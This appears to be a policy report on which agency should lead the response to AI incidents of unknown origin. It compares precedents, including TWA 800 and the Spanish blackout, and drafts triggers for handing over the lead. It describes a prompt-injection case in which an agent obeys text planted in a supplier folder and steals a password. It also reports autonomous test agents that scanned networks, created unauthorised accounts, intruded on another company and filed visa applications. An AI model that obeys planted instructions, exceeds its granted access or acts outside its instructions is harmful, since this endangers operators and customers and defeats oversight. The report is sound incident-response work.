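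Some cases will still be difficult because an instruction can set a goal without naming a method. If the planted text had asked for customer records "by any means", the request would have covered stealing a password. For a narrower request, responders could imagine the same words coming from an employee. An engineer who asked the agent for a list of pump models would not be telling it to steal a password. The developer can also rerun the agent with the request coming from a legitimate user. If the agent steals the password again, its behaviour does not depend on an adversary.

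Operators may copy the footnote into their own procedures, even though it does not determine who leads. A company that uses the broad reading would report an attack and might never tell the developer how the model reacts to a blocked email, while other companies would continue to run the same model.

### Three rules applied to one incident

Suppose the chain at the water company began a day earlier, on Friday, when an engineer accidentally let anyone on the internet add files to the supplier folder. The outsider used this access on Saturday, and the agent went beyond the planted request on Sunday. Assume the company is American, the incident is significant enough for the federal cyber directive to apply, and the duty engineer has frozen the agent.

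| Rule | Classification | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| First cause | Accident | Water regulators |
| Cause that most needs action now | Attack, because the outsider may still have access | FBI for the investigation, CISA for protecting systems |
| Link by link | Accident, then attack, then autonomous misbehaviour | Water regulators for the open folder, FBI and CISA for the planted text and any intruder, no designated body for the agent's behaviour |

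In Britain the choice of rule would matter less for the water supply itself, because the environment department would lead on that under any rule.

Classifying by first cause suits a final report meant to prevent the next incident. It is less useful early in the response, because investigators often don't find the first cause until the end. The result also depends on how far back they look. For example, the engineer may have opened the folder because a manager had cut the time for checking changes. Almost every incident has some human error behind it, so this rule would tend to classify attacks and misbehaviour as accidents.

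The most urgent cause is easier to identify, and addressing it first puts effort where delay would do the most harm. But which cause is most urgent changes during the response. The agent was the most urgent problem until the engineer froze it. Once the company has closed the folder and shut out the intruder, the model may become the most urgent problem again if other utilities run copies of it.

Classifying an incident link by link gives the most accurate account. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* supports this approach, arguing that separate categories can split a single causal incident and hide where it crossed a safety boundary. The survey recommends identifying the step at which something took on a new role. In this case, a supplier's document became an instruction, and a password on a server became the agent's means of access. The survey proposes this as a method of analysis and does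 not test it in emergencies.

Responders already divide work among separate owners. CISA's draft national response plan (2025) adds the affected organisation's own response as a fourth line of work alongside the three federal ones. But these lines are based on tasks rather than on the causes that a link-by-link classification identifies. Even the fourth line does not clearly cover a misbehaving model, so the officer would still have to find an owner for that link. Separate owners also need a coordinator, especially when one wants to restore a server that another wants to keep as evidence.

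This method also lets the officer judge each link separately, so the probabilities of attack, accident and misbehaviour need not add up to 100%. In the invented case, the officer might be 95% sure that the engineer exposed the folder, 80% sure that an outsider planted the text and 70% sure that the agent went beyond that text.

The officer should choose who leads the response that night based on the most urgent cause, and start recording each link in the chain of causes at the same time. They can leave identifying the first cause to the final report.

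### While an adversary may still have access

Responders should take precautions against a live attacker until they can rule one out, even if an accident or misbehaviour seems more likely. At the water company, this means keeping the agent frozen and the supplier folder closed. Staff should discuss the response on phones and accounts that the agent could never reach. If they have to rebuild a machine, they should use a copy from before the first suspicious access, or from before Friday if they cannot date that access.

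CISA's November alert also advises organisations to practise collecting disk images and memory captures quickly, which will help whatever the incident's origin.

While taking these precautions, the company should keep working on the other links. It should ask the developer whether the model has stolen passwords elsewhere, and its engineers should look for the wrong setting.

Even if investigators find an engineer's mistake or prove that the agent exceeded its instructions, the water company can't yet relax, because an intruder may have exploited either. It can relax once investigators have closed every route by which an outsider could have reached the agent, replaced every credential the agent could have read and explained the agent's connections to outside addresses. They still need to identify the owner of the storage address.

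## One lead agency or parallel tracks while the origin is unknown

At the water company, the police want to find whoever planted the text in the supplier folder, the water regulator wants the pumps back on automatic control, and somebody outside the company has to get an explanation from the agent's developer. When these jobs conflict, for example over whether to rebuild a server or keep it as evidence, someone has to decide between them. The origin of the incident would normally help determine who decides, but nobody knows it yet.

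In the earlier loss calculation, parallel tracks were the better choice only if they took few resources to run, and that depends largely on how the bodies divide the decisions.

### Five possible arrangements

A government could put a security body or a civilian regulator in charge by default. It could instead appoint a coordinator with no stake in any one explanation, such as a cabinet office. It could also set up a unified command, or run parallel investigations that share evidence.

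Unified command comes from American emergency management. When a fire or chemical spill falls under several agencies, each sends a commander. The commanders agree on one set of objectives and one plan, and a single operations chief carries it out. This integrates the agencies more closely than the coordination group under the federal cyber directive does, since that group's members run three concurrent lines of work.

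The table lists possible answers to four practical questions under each arrangement. "Restart" includes any decision to keep the agent off after the duty engineer has paused it.

| Arrangement | Shutdown and restart | Evidence | Public statements | Disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security lead | Security body, after consulting the regulator | Security body, perhaps under secrecy rules | Security body | Security body decides |
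| Civilian lead | Regulator, after consulting the police | Regulator, with copies for the police | Regulator | Regulator decides, except on police powers |
| Neutral coordinator | Coordinator, on advice from both | A custodian the coordinator appoints | Coordinator | Coordinator decides |
| Unified command | Commanders together, through one operations chief | One joint evidence team | One spokesperson for all | Commanders negotiate, then ask ministers |
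| Separate tracks | Either track can order a pause; both must agree to a restart | A neutral custodian gives both the same copies | Agreed facts from one spokesperson | A tie-breaker named in advance |

None of these arrangements creates new legal powers, so an American water regulator appointed as lead would still have little hold over the developer.

A security lead might classify the logs, which would prevent the developer's engineers from reading them without clearance. A civilian lead would probably share more, but might never see an intelligence warning about the intruder. A neutral coordinator has no stake in the answer, but knows the least about either subject and may put off a decision when two specialists disagree. Unified command works well at a fire because all the agencies want to put the fire out. It would be harder in an AI incident if the police wanted secrecy and the regulator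 wanted to warn other utilities.

### Speed, one voice and accountability

The first argument for a single lead agency is speed, since one official can decide in minutes what two agencies might argue about for hours. Speed matters for choices that involve a trade-off, such as whether to rebuild the server. It matters less for stopping the agent, because a rule that lets either agency order a pause is just as fast. A single organisation can also be slow, as OpenAI was in stopping its own agents on July 19.

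A single lead agency also means that the public and other operators hear one account of the incident. If the police hint at a foreign attack while the regulator blames a setting, a neighbouring utility won't know whether to change its passwords or check its configuration. But two investigations can share a spokesperson, and a confident account that turns out to be wrong does more damage than two cautious ones.

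The objection that parallel tracks weaken accountability is harder to answer. When one agency leads, legislators know whom to question afterwards, but two agencies can each claim that a missed task, such as phoning the developer, was the other's job. Written lists of who does what would help, but they will always leave out some tasks.

The main attraction of parallel tracks is that nobody drops an explanation too early. Police officers are trained to look for an offender and safety inspectors for a fault, so an agency in sole charge may give the other possibility little attention. A good lead agency would assign a second team to test the alternatives, but that team would report to the same boss and compete for the same staff, so its work would be easy to cut.

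Parallel tracks also avoid a delay if the leading explanation changes, because the second body already has the logs and knows the people involved. But they require two teams for every incident, including the many that may turn out to be typing errors. Few people can examine a misbehaving model, so governments should probably keep full parallel tracks for serious incidents and have the two bodies talk by phone about the rest.

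These arguments are mostly about different activities, so a government can act on both. A single decision-maker is more useful for running the response, and a second set of investigators is more useful for finding the origin.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND, a US research organisation, has tested how senior officials might react when they don't know who is behind an AI-enabled attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of one scenario, each with different players acting as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis.

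In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks were under way around the world. The organisers did not tell the players who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading worldwide and had started taking over factories. Nobody knew the agents' motives.

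The players' preferred response depended heavily on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the incident an act of war and wanted an assertive response to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that might include China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted to get China's help quickly to lock down networks. They regarded these options as mutually exclusive, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time.

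They also identified what they called "no-regret" responses, which were worth taking whatever the origin, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. In the second turn, players in all four runs wanted to counterattack the agents but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

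Players disagreed most clearly about what the public should do, which two of the groups discussed. Some thought the threat might justify asking people to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that civilians would wreck systems the country needed for its recovery. Neither group reached agreement.

Smith and colleagues do not address which agency should lead, and the exercise did not compare different arrangements. It does support separating decisions that depend on the cause from those that don't. One commander can immediately order steps that are worth taking whatever the cause, while the other decisions wait for better evidence. Waiting would be difficult, though, because players said uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action.

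The results come from notetakers' summaries, which don't record how many players favoured each option. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials and the rest were analysts. The players knew the exercise was about advanced AI, so they may have considered a rogue agent sooner than officials would in a real incident.

### When an outbreak may be deliberate

Police and public health officials have dealt with a similar problem for longer. A cluster of anthrax cases may come from infected animals or from a terrorist, and the first patients look much the same either way. According to the FBI's *Criminal and Epidemiological Investigations Handbook* (2015), the two professions often ran separate investigations in the past, and knowing too little about each other could limit both. The US public health agency, CDC, traces its joint protocol with the FBI to the anthrax attacks of 2001.

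Under the American model, health officials or police contact the other side when they see an agreed warning sign, without waiting for proof. Health officials might find plague in a region where it does not normally occur, or a large number of unexplained deaths, while police might seize equipment for growing bacteria. The two sides then hold a conference call, typically with the local FBI coordinator for weapons of mass destruction, the state epidemiologist and a laboratory director.

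Participants on the call place the incident in one of three categories. If a natural source is highly likely, public health officials investigate alone. If the exposure may have been deliberate, public health officials look for its source while the FBI searches its intelligence, either separately or together, and the two share relevant findings. If there are reasonable grounds to believe the exposure was deliberate, such as a patient testing positive for a dangerous agent with no natural explanation, the two begin a joint investigation and the FBI opens a case. Participants can change the category as evidence arrives, or postpone the judgement if they know too little.

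In a joint interview, the health investigator normally introduces the police officer, explains why the officer is there and asks the first questions. The officer then asks about a possible crime. One interview is less tiring for a sick patient than two, and it avoids conflicting statements that could damage a prosecution. A patient who won't talk in front of the police can ask the officer to leave, and can tell the health investigator privately about sensitive matters such as drug use. Under the model, officers should not pursue petty offences that come up, although they may return to them later. Afterwards, the interviewers compare notes.

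The police and the health authority must also each get the other's permission before passing on its information. As a safety exception, officers must tell health staff at once if a patient has a history of violence. When lives depend on fast sampling and testing, these take priority over normal evidence procedures.

Much of this could carry over to AI incidents. A safety investigator and a police officer could question the water company's engineer together, starting with what the agent did. The advice about petty offences would help if the engineer had shared a password against company rules and was afraid to admit it. Private conversations would be harder to arrange than with patients, who are usually victims, because a developer's employee may have information that exposes the company to a lawsuit or a colleague to prosecution.

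A bigger difference is that the outbreak model has only two origins, natural and deliberate, and a capable body for each. Autonomous misbehaviour has no equivalent of the public health service. The model is also official advice about how investigators should work, so it is weak evidence of how well they work in practice, though its spread suggests that agencies find it useful. The FBI (2023), for example, describes a training course that applies it to animal and plant diseases, under an agreement with the agriculture department.

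### Spain's blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 on April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their electricity. The blackout did not involve AI, but the authorities investigated sabotage and technical failure at the same time, and most of those inquiries have now finished.

| Inquiry | Led by | Opened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | A judge of the Audiencia Nacional, the court that handles terrorism | April 29, 2025 | Closed January 12, 2026, with no sign of sabotage |
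| Spanish government committee | The minister responsible for energy | April 30, 2025 | Findings presented June 17, 2025: no evidence of a cyberattack, several technical causes |
| European technical panel | Experts from the Austrian and Hungarian grid operators | May 12, 2025 | Final report March 20, 2026: many interacting technical causes |

The judge, José Luis Calama, began investigating the day after the blackout. In its order, the Audiencia Nacional (2025) acknowledged that the cause was unknown and named cyberterrorism as one possibility. It gave the National Cryptologic Centre (part of the intelligence service), the police and the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, ten days to submit reports. Calama also made the file secret at the prosecutors' request, according to The Insider. Red Eléctrica told reporters that there had been no intrusion into its control systems, according to The Sun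 Malaysia. The operator turned out to be right, but it was an awkward source for this claim because its own management of the grid was an obvious alternative explanation for the blackout.

The government ran its inquiry on something close to parallel tracks under a single chair. It put a civilian minister in charge but gave the security services a large part. Comité 28A's public report, *Informe no confidencial*, describes two working groups, one for cybersecurity and one for the operation of the grid. An energy official from the second group also attended the first.

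The cybersecurity group used more than 75 people and inspected 14 companies on site, according to the committee's slides, *Análisis de las circunstancias que concurrieron en el cero eléctrico* (2025). It found security weaknesses but no evidence that a cyber incident had caused the blackout. The other group found that the system had too little capacity to control voltage and that power plants had disconnected as the voltage rose, some apparently when they should not have. Both groups finished within 50 days of the blackout.

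The companies supplied their data voluntarily, which caused difficulties. At one stage the committee was still waiting for information from more than 30 companies and control centres, Crónica Económica reported. The committee later asked 67 organisations for permission to publish their data, and only one agreed outright. Relying on voluntary supply would be riskier in an AI incident, because a provider may delete its logs within weeks.

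The European panel handled conflicts of interest better than the Spanish inquiries did. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a page by the association of European grid operators (ENTSO-E), says that experts from two unaffected operators chaired the panel. One of its 49 members represented Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, so the panel had the company's knowledge without putting the company in charge.

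Judge Calama closed the sabotage inquiry into the April 2025 blackout because he found no "minimal indications" of terrorism, according to Orain's *The National High Court has shelved the blackout case* (2026). Police had reviewed 8,028 recordings and 1,296 emails from Red Eléctrica, according to El Cronista's *El juez archiva la causa del apagón eléctrico de abril de 2025*. The judge also drew on the government committee's report, and left any dispute between the electricity companies to administrative or civil proceedings.

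Those proceedings continue. In October 2026, the Spanish energy regulator expected to close about 50 penalty cases in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026). El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reported that by December 3 the regulator had calculated the first penalties, for minor infringements.

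Spain's experience is fairly good evidence that a secret sabotage inquiry doesn't have to delay a technical one. The committee published its technical findings in the second month, while the court kept its case open for more than eight. If the engineers had waited for the judge to rule out terrorism, Spain would have gone the rest of 2025 without an official explanation of how to prevent another blackout.

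The agreement between the inquiries is weaker evidence than it appears, because they were not independent. The National Cryptologic Centre worked for both the judge and the committee, and the judge relied partly on the committee's conclusions. If the security services had missed an intruder, both inquiries would probably have missed it too.

The case also provides little evidence about who should command an emergency, because the grid was meeting almost all demand by 7 the next morning, before the committee existed. At the water company, by contrast, the investigators would be working while others were still deciding whether to restart the agent.

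### Minimum rules for parallel tracks

Parallel tracks need a few rules that both bodies have accepted before an incident. The time limits below are suggestions for exercises to test.

1. **One custodian holds the evidence.** The custodian takes the original records, fingerprints them and gives both tracks identical copies. Each track hands over new evidence within four hours. If it must keep something secret, it states that it is withholding material and whether this affects safety.
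2. **Either track can order a pause, but a restart needs both.** Protecting life comes before preserving evidence.
3. **A named official breaks ties.** If the two leads can't agree within 30 minutes, this person decides. In Britain it could be someone in the Cabinet Office, and in the United States someone on the National Security Council staff, provided that the president has delegated the authority. The official rules on the disputed action and leaves the question of origin to the investigators.
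4. **One spokesperson gives out agreed facts.** Neither track publishes its own theory of the origin while the other is still testing an alternative.
5. **The tracks question witnesses together where they can.** They agree beforehand on what a witness may say in private and which minor breaches they will overlook.
6. **Both tracks report at a fixed time.** The first review might come after 12 hours and later ones daily. Each track writes down its probabilities before seeing the other's, and the tie-breaker decides whether both still have useful work to do. Without a review, a track can stay open long after it has stopped finding anything. That may be reasonable for a court, but the water company would be running its pumps by hand the whole time.
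7. **Nobody with a stake in the answer holds the evidence or breaks ties.** This excludes the operator and the developer, although both should supply experts. It also excludes a public body whose own test may have caused the incident, as the AI Security Institute's did in July 2026.

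## When leadership should change hands

Suppose on Monday morning the water company's investigators find out who owns the outside storage address. If a criminal has been using it to collect customer records, the police have a strong claim to take over. If the agent opened the account itself, the police may have little left to do, and somebody needs to examine the model. Officials who haven't agreed in advance when leadership should move will have to negotiate while staff are still running the pumps by hand.

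A handoff rule has to settle six matters:

- the finding that triggers the transfer
- how strong the evidence must be
- who certifies it
- what passes to the new lead (authority, evidence, staff)
- what the old lead keeps
- how leadership can return

### The aviation rule

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air crashes in the United States. Under *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, its investigation normally has priority over any other federal agency's. Under the NTSB's regulations, reproduced by FindLaw, this priority means that the NTSB has the first right to reach the wreckage and interview witnesses, and that it alone decides when and how anyone tests the evidence.

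The NTSB must give up this priority to the FBI if the Attorney General, after consulting the NTSB's chairman, notifies the NTSB that circumstances "reasonably indicate" that the crash "may have been caused" by an intentional criminal act. This standard is low because the Attorney General doesn't have to think a crime is more likely than not. The Attorney General also heads the department that contains the FBI, so the department that gains the lead decides whether to transfer it, and the chairman can object but can't veto the decision.

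Only priority passes to the FBI. The NTSB keeps its staff and its authority to continue its own investigation. Under a milder provision, if a federal law enforcement agency tells the NTSB that it suspects a crime, the NTSB keeps the lead but must make sure the evidence is preserved.

The statute has no procedure for giving priority back. There may be one in the NTSB and FBI's 1977 agreement on crash investigations, which Congress told them to revise in 2000 and again in 2003.

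### TWA Flight 800

The rule followed a dispute over TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747 that exploded off Long Island on July 17, 1996, killing all 230 people on board. Investigators considered a bomb, a missile and a mechanical failure. Terrorism was a reasonable suspicion at first, because the aircraft had come down for no apparent reason and most of the wreckage lay on the sea floor. The FBI took charge, but Senator Charles Grassley said at a 1999 hearing that there was much doubt about whether it had the legal authority to do so (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Administrative Oversight of the Investigation of TWA Flight 800*, 2000).

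Michael Marx, formerly the NTSB's chief metallurgist, testified that the bomb and missile theories became unreasonable in the autumn of 1996. By then, most of the wreckage was in a hangar and showed no damage from a bomb or missile. He also testified that the FBI controlled photography there. The FBI developed all the film, and he never received the pictures its photographer took for him that October.

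The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF), which investigates arson and explosions, concluded on January 20, 1997, that a mechanical failure in the centre fuel tank was the likely cause. GAO's *FBI* (1999), an inquiry by Congress's audit office, traced what happened to ATF's report. ATF first tried to deliver it to the FBI on March 13. James Kallstrom, who ran the FBI's New York office, at first refused it, then accepted it but told ATF not to give it to the NTSB. At his request, the Treasury official who oversaw ATF ordered it to comply. The NTSB obtained an unofficial copy but could not cite it when pressing the aviation regulator to make airlines act faster on the tanks.

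FBI officials told GAO they believed they had forwarded the report, but conceded that it might not have arrived. They had also been wary of sharing sensitive material because the NTSB lets outside parties, such as airlines and manufacturers, take part in its investigations. That concern was fair, since those companies may have an interest in the result, but it doesn't explain why the NTSB's own staff could not have an official copy. According to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI Accused of Risking Safety in TWA 800 Case*, Kallstrom's successor called the investigation one of the FBI's finest, but said the bureau had since changed its policies to cooperate better.

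The FBI ended its inquiry on November 18, 1997, after 16 months, having found no evidence of a crime, as the Los Angeles Times' *FBI Ends Probe of TWA Flight 800 Crash* reported. Lopez wrote in FlightGlobal that the investigation became the NTSB's sole responsibility only then. The safety investigators therefore regained sole leadership ten months after ATF's report, and about a year after Marx thought the wreckage had ruled out an attack. In its final report, adopted on August 23, 2000, the NTSB blamed an explosion of fuel vapour in the tank, most likely set off by a short circuit.

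The NTSB asked Congress for priority in all cases, including intentional ones. The House Transportation Committee's *National Transportation Safety Board Amendments Act of 1999* (1999) records the NTSB's argument that, without a clear rule, the outcome could depend on the personalities involved. The NTSB's main example was TWA 800. The Senate Commerce Committee's *National Transportation Safety Board Amendments* (2000) names three other cases, including the ValuJet crash, in which criminal inquiries had interfered with the NTSB's work. Congress confirmed the NTSB's normal priority but added the transfer of leadership to the FBI, which took effect on November 1, 2000.

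The new rule would have settled who had authority over the TWA 800 investigation, but probably not much else. The circumstances of July 1996 would almost certainly have met the "may have been caused" standard, so the FBI would have led lawfully. The statute would not have required the FBI to step back that autumn. Federal law already required agencies to exchange information about a crash promptly, but ATF's report did not officially reach the NTSB. That duty had no fixed deadline, and nobody was responsible for checking that agencies had met it.

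### West, Texas

On April 17, 2013, a fire at a fertiliser warehouse in West, Texas, detonated a store of ammonium nitrate, killing 15 people. ATF and the state fire marshal's office took control of the site. The Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but does not prosecute or regulate, sent 18 people within a day.

A letter to Congress from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2013) describes the next month. ATF at first kept CSB investigators off the site, then gave them limited access on condition that they interviewed no witnesses. That ban lasted almost three weeks. When the CSB began its interviews, four armed agents took its first witness away for about four hours. ATF measured the crater, refused to share the measurements and then dug the crater up, so nobody could measure it again. The criminal investigators held that there could be only one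 version of events and one report.

This is one side's account, written to win a senator's help, but much of it is specific and dated. Whatever anyone's motives, the first team had dug up the crater, so a second team could not have examined it later.

The two agencies already had an agreement dating from July 2001, according to EHS Today's *CSB, ATF Agreement to Improve Chemical Safety, Prevention* (2001). Under ATF and CSB's *Memorandum of Understanding*, ATF treats a fire or explosion as a potential crime "unless determined otherwise". ATF leads if the incident proves criminal and leaves the scene if it does not. This rule provides for returning leadership, but it has no deadline and does not cover an incident whose cause remains unknown. On May 16, 2013, ATF announced that the cause was "undetermined", with an electrical fault, a golf cart and an intentional act all still possible. The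 state's assistant fire marshal then said the evidence would stay with the criminal investigation.

In May 2016, ATF ruled that the 2013 fire at a Texas fertilizer plant was arson. It said it had "hypothesized, tested and eliminated" every viable accidental and natural cause, according to Claims Journal's *Arson Blamed for Deadly Texas Fertilizer Plant Blast in 2013* (2016). Fire-safety experts generally reject inferring arson by ruling out other causes. ATF said it had proof but would not describe it, and by February 2021 it had named no suspect, according to Texas Public Radio's *New Details Emerge About The Federal Fallout Of The 2013 Explosion* (2021). Jordan Barab, a former deputy head of the workplace-safety regulator, argued that the fire should not have caused an explosion, whoever started it. Similarly, an agent that reads a planted request to steal passwords should not carry it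 out, whoever planted it.

Handoffs between the same agencies can go more smoothly. After an explosion at a Tennessee explosives plant killed 16 people on October 10, 2025, ATF examined the site and returned it to the company. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2025) announced on October 27 that it was sending its team and had been in regular contact with ATF throughout.

### Easier to pass to the police than to pass back

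US plans for biological incidents have an even lower threshold than aviation law. Under FEMA's 2023 *Biological Incident Annex*, officials treat every suspected criminal release as intentional until the Attorney General, acting through the FBI, decides otherwise. The FBI leads the law enforcement response while the health department leads the medical one, so patients can get care before the origin is known.

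The plan sets a two-hour target for a federal call after a confirmed detection by the government's air-monitoring network, but sets no time for the FBI to step back. The timing depends on the "unique aspects, complexity, and magnitude" of each case, and the FBI winds down its own operations in consultation with emergency managers and health officials.

| US scheme | Passing the lead to a security body | Passing it back |
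|---|---|---|
| Air crashes | Attorney General finds that a crime may have caused the crash | No procedure in the statute |
| Chemical fires and explosions | ATF treats the scene as a potential crime from the start | ATF leaves if the incident is not criminal, with no deadline |
| Suspected biological attacks | Suspicion is enough | Case by case |
| Significant cyber incidents | FBI leads threat response from the start | No procedure in the directive |

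All four schemes give a security body a clear way to take the lead. Only the chemical agreement states a condition for handing it back, and that condition was nearly useless at West because it had no deadline.

Some asymmetry is reasonable, because one bomb fragment can establish a crime but no single object can rule one out. If the police leave too early, an attacker may also strike again, whereas if they stay too long, they mostly delay other people's work. But that delay can be dangerous too, as it was for passengers on other 747s. In each scheme, the security body or its parent department also largely decides when that body leaves, and has little incentive to hurry.

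### Draft triggers for AI incidents

The triggers below assume that an incident of unknown origin starts on parallel tracks. They use the same three confidence levels as a provisional classification, but apply them to the finding. "Misbehaviour lead" means whichever body a government chooses to lead on autonomous misbehaviour. The time limits are proposals that officials should test in exercises.

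| Trigger | Observable finding | Confidence | Decision due | New lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown origin | An agent has done harm and nobody knows who instructed it | Low | 1 hour | Parallel tracks |
| Attack | A person's command or a planted instruction matches the harmful actions, or an intruder controlled the agent's account | Moderate | 4 hours | Security body |
| Fault | A wrong setting or defect explains the actions, the agent bypassed no restriction, and a search of prompts, documents and memory finds no hostile instruction | Moderate | 24 hours | Sector's civilian regulator |
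| Misbehaviour | The operator's records tie the activity to its own agent, the instructions do not call for it, and the agent worked around a restriction | High for the agent's role, moderate for the lack of instructions | 12 hours | Misbehaviour lead |
| Recurrence | The behaviour continues in other runs, or in a replay, without the supposed fault | Moderate | 24 hours | Misbehaviour lead |
| Expiry | A security body has led for 72 hours without new evidence of an adversary | Low | At 72 hours, unless renewed | Parallel tracks |

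The attack trigger should require stronger evidence than the aviation statute does. In aviation, a civilian body starts in sole charge, so a low standard is the only way to bring in the FBI early. When investigations run in parallel, the police are already working and can wait for evidence of a real instruction or intruder before taking over. If several triggers apply and an intruder may still have access, the attack trigger should take precedence.

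The misbehaviour trigger doesn't require anyone to know why the model acted, because finding out can take months. The expiry trigger can apply at low confidence because a mistake does less harm. It ends the security body's sole leadership but lets its investigation continue.

The official who breaks ties between parallel tracks should certify each transfer of leadership after hearing from both leads. The official's deadline is counted from when an investigator sends both leads the finding and its evidence. If the official misses the deadline, the incident returns to parallel tracks, so one body cannot stay in charge just because the official failed to decide.

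The new lead takes over decisions about restarting the system and gets first access to witnesses and to the developer's time. It doesn't need exclusive control of the evidence, because every team can have its own copy of a log, whereas investigators at West were competing for one crater. Teams are more likely to compete for the developer's staff and its model, so the lead should decide whose replay runs first. Two investigators from the outgoing body should stay for a week to explain what it has done and which accounts, if any, it is watching.

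The outgoing body keeps its copies, its own inquiry and its power to order a pause. Any finding that affects safety elsewhere should reach every body within 24 hours, regardless of who leads. In the TWA 800 investigation, ATF's report took 52 days to reach the FBI.

### The draft applied to July 2026

| Date (2026) | Finding available | Result under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | OpenAI traces a scan of its own network to agents in a test | Misbehaviour trigger, with a decision by June 28 |
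| July 5 | OpenAI finds an unauthorised account on its package server | Parallel tracks, then the misbehaviour trigger once someone connects the account with the June alert |
| July 13 to 16 | Hugging Face finds an autonomous intruder with no known operator | Parallel tracks |
| July 19 | OpenAI traces a new alert to the same kind of test | Misbehaviour trigger for OpenAI's network, with a decision by July 20 |
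| July 20 | The companies match credentials, and OpenAI's records tie the intrusion to its tests | Misbehaviour trigger for Hugging Face, with a decision by July 21 |

In the Hugging Face intrusion, the draft would have changed the lead at about the time OpenAI came forward anyway. Its main benefit would have been to prevent a premature transfer. Hugging Face had good evidence of a break-in but no evidence that a human had instructed it, so the attack trigger would not have applied. Under the aviation standard, the company's July 16 notice would probably have been enough to put the FBI in sole charge. A 72-hour expiry would then have ended the FBI's sole charge on July 19, a day before the companies found the link.

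The draft could have made much more difference on June 27, but only if a public body had been told about the finding. The triggers would therefore need a reporting duty that covers developers' internal tests. Even then, officials might have agreed with OpenAI that agents scanning a company's own network during a hacking exercise were nothing to worry about.

The other incidents that month expose a different weakness in the draft, which limits how long officials can take to act on a finding but not how long investigators can take to make one. The UK AI Security Institute had compared enough runs to meet the recurrence trigger within a week of discovering its incident, but Anthropic did not publish its replay results until nearly seven weeks after its search began. A civilian regulator that takes over after an apparent fault should therefore ask for a comparison with other runs in its first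 week and leave the slower replays for later.

### Gaming, delay and disputed findings

Publishing the triggers would help people who want to manipulate them. An attacker could plant a wrong setting for investigators to find, much as Stuxnet's makers made sabotage look like failing machinery. An operator could withhold its prompts so that nobody can show its agent acted without orders, or describe a misbehaving product as the victim of hackers. Officials can make manipulation harder by taking records from the model's provider as well as the operator, and by refusing to use the fault trigger while relevant records are missing. But if one company is both operator and provider, as OpenAI was, officials would have to rely on the victim's logs and whatever outside investigators can obtain.

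A security agency could also get around the expiry trigger by renewing its lead indefinitely. For each renewal, the agency should therefore cite new evidence rather than just say that the investigation is continuing, and the certifying official should have clearance to read that evidence.

Transfers also cause delay, which is a more ordinary problem. Each one takes experienced people away from the incident to brief their successors, and the evidence may point in a new direction the next day. One remedy is to keep each new lead in place for at least 24 hours unless the attack trigger applies. The wrong body might then lead for a day, but that seems better than changing leads twice in an afternoon.

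Foreign governments may dispute the certification. In November 1999, NTSB investigators began to suspect that the crash of EgyptAir Flight 990 was deliberate, and the NTSB was ready to hand the case to the FBI. Egyptian officials protested that the evidence was too weak, and the NTSB deferred the decision, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Official Suggests Flight 990 Downed by ‘Deliberate Act’*. A government could object just as strongly to a finding that its intelligence service had directed an AI agent, or that its leading AI company had lost control of one. Deferring the decision does less harm if both kinds of investigator already have the evidence, which is another reason to fall back on parallel tracks.

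The hardest certification disputes will probably be about what investigators did not find. The attack trigger requires a command, a planted instruction or an intruder, so officials could not use it by ruling out accidents one at a time, as ATF said it had done at West. But the fault and misbehaviour triggers depend partly on investigators not finding an instruction, and a security agency can always object that nobody has searched the training data. The certifying official will have to decide when investigators have searched enough, and may get it wrong. If someone later finds a planted instruction, the attack trigger applies again and the security body has four hours to take back the lead.

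## Which body should lead when the AI system itself misbehaved

The draft triggers send some incidents to a "misbehaviour lead", but no government has appointed a body to that role. At the water company, the duty engineer would already have frozen the agent by the time the lead took over. The lead would have to find out who else runs the same model, get any dangerous copies stopped, and have somebody explain the behaviour.

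No existing body is well equipped both to stop the copies and to explain the behaviour. Stopping the copies might take hours, and the official in charge needs legal authority and a developer who can be reached at any time. Explaining the behaviour might take months, and requires an investigator who can run the model and has no stake in whether the developer, the operator or a government tester is at fault.

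### Who has acted since July 2026

The main federal response to the summer's incidents is a White House task force. President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4 to "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society (Geller, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The task force adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day window for deciding how the government should handle AI, which ends in mid-February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability". That report could recommend a lead agency for misbehaving models, although the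 announced topics do not mention one.

The task force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate fixes, but *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the first meeting discussed no new laws or rules. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the vice chairs, is to build a system for developers to give early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. An agent can do that without breaking into anything, so a body that handles only cybersecurity might have had no reason to take the case.

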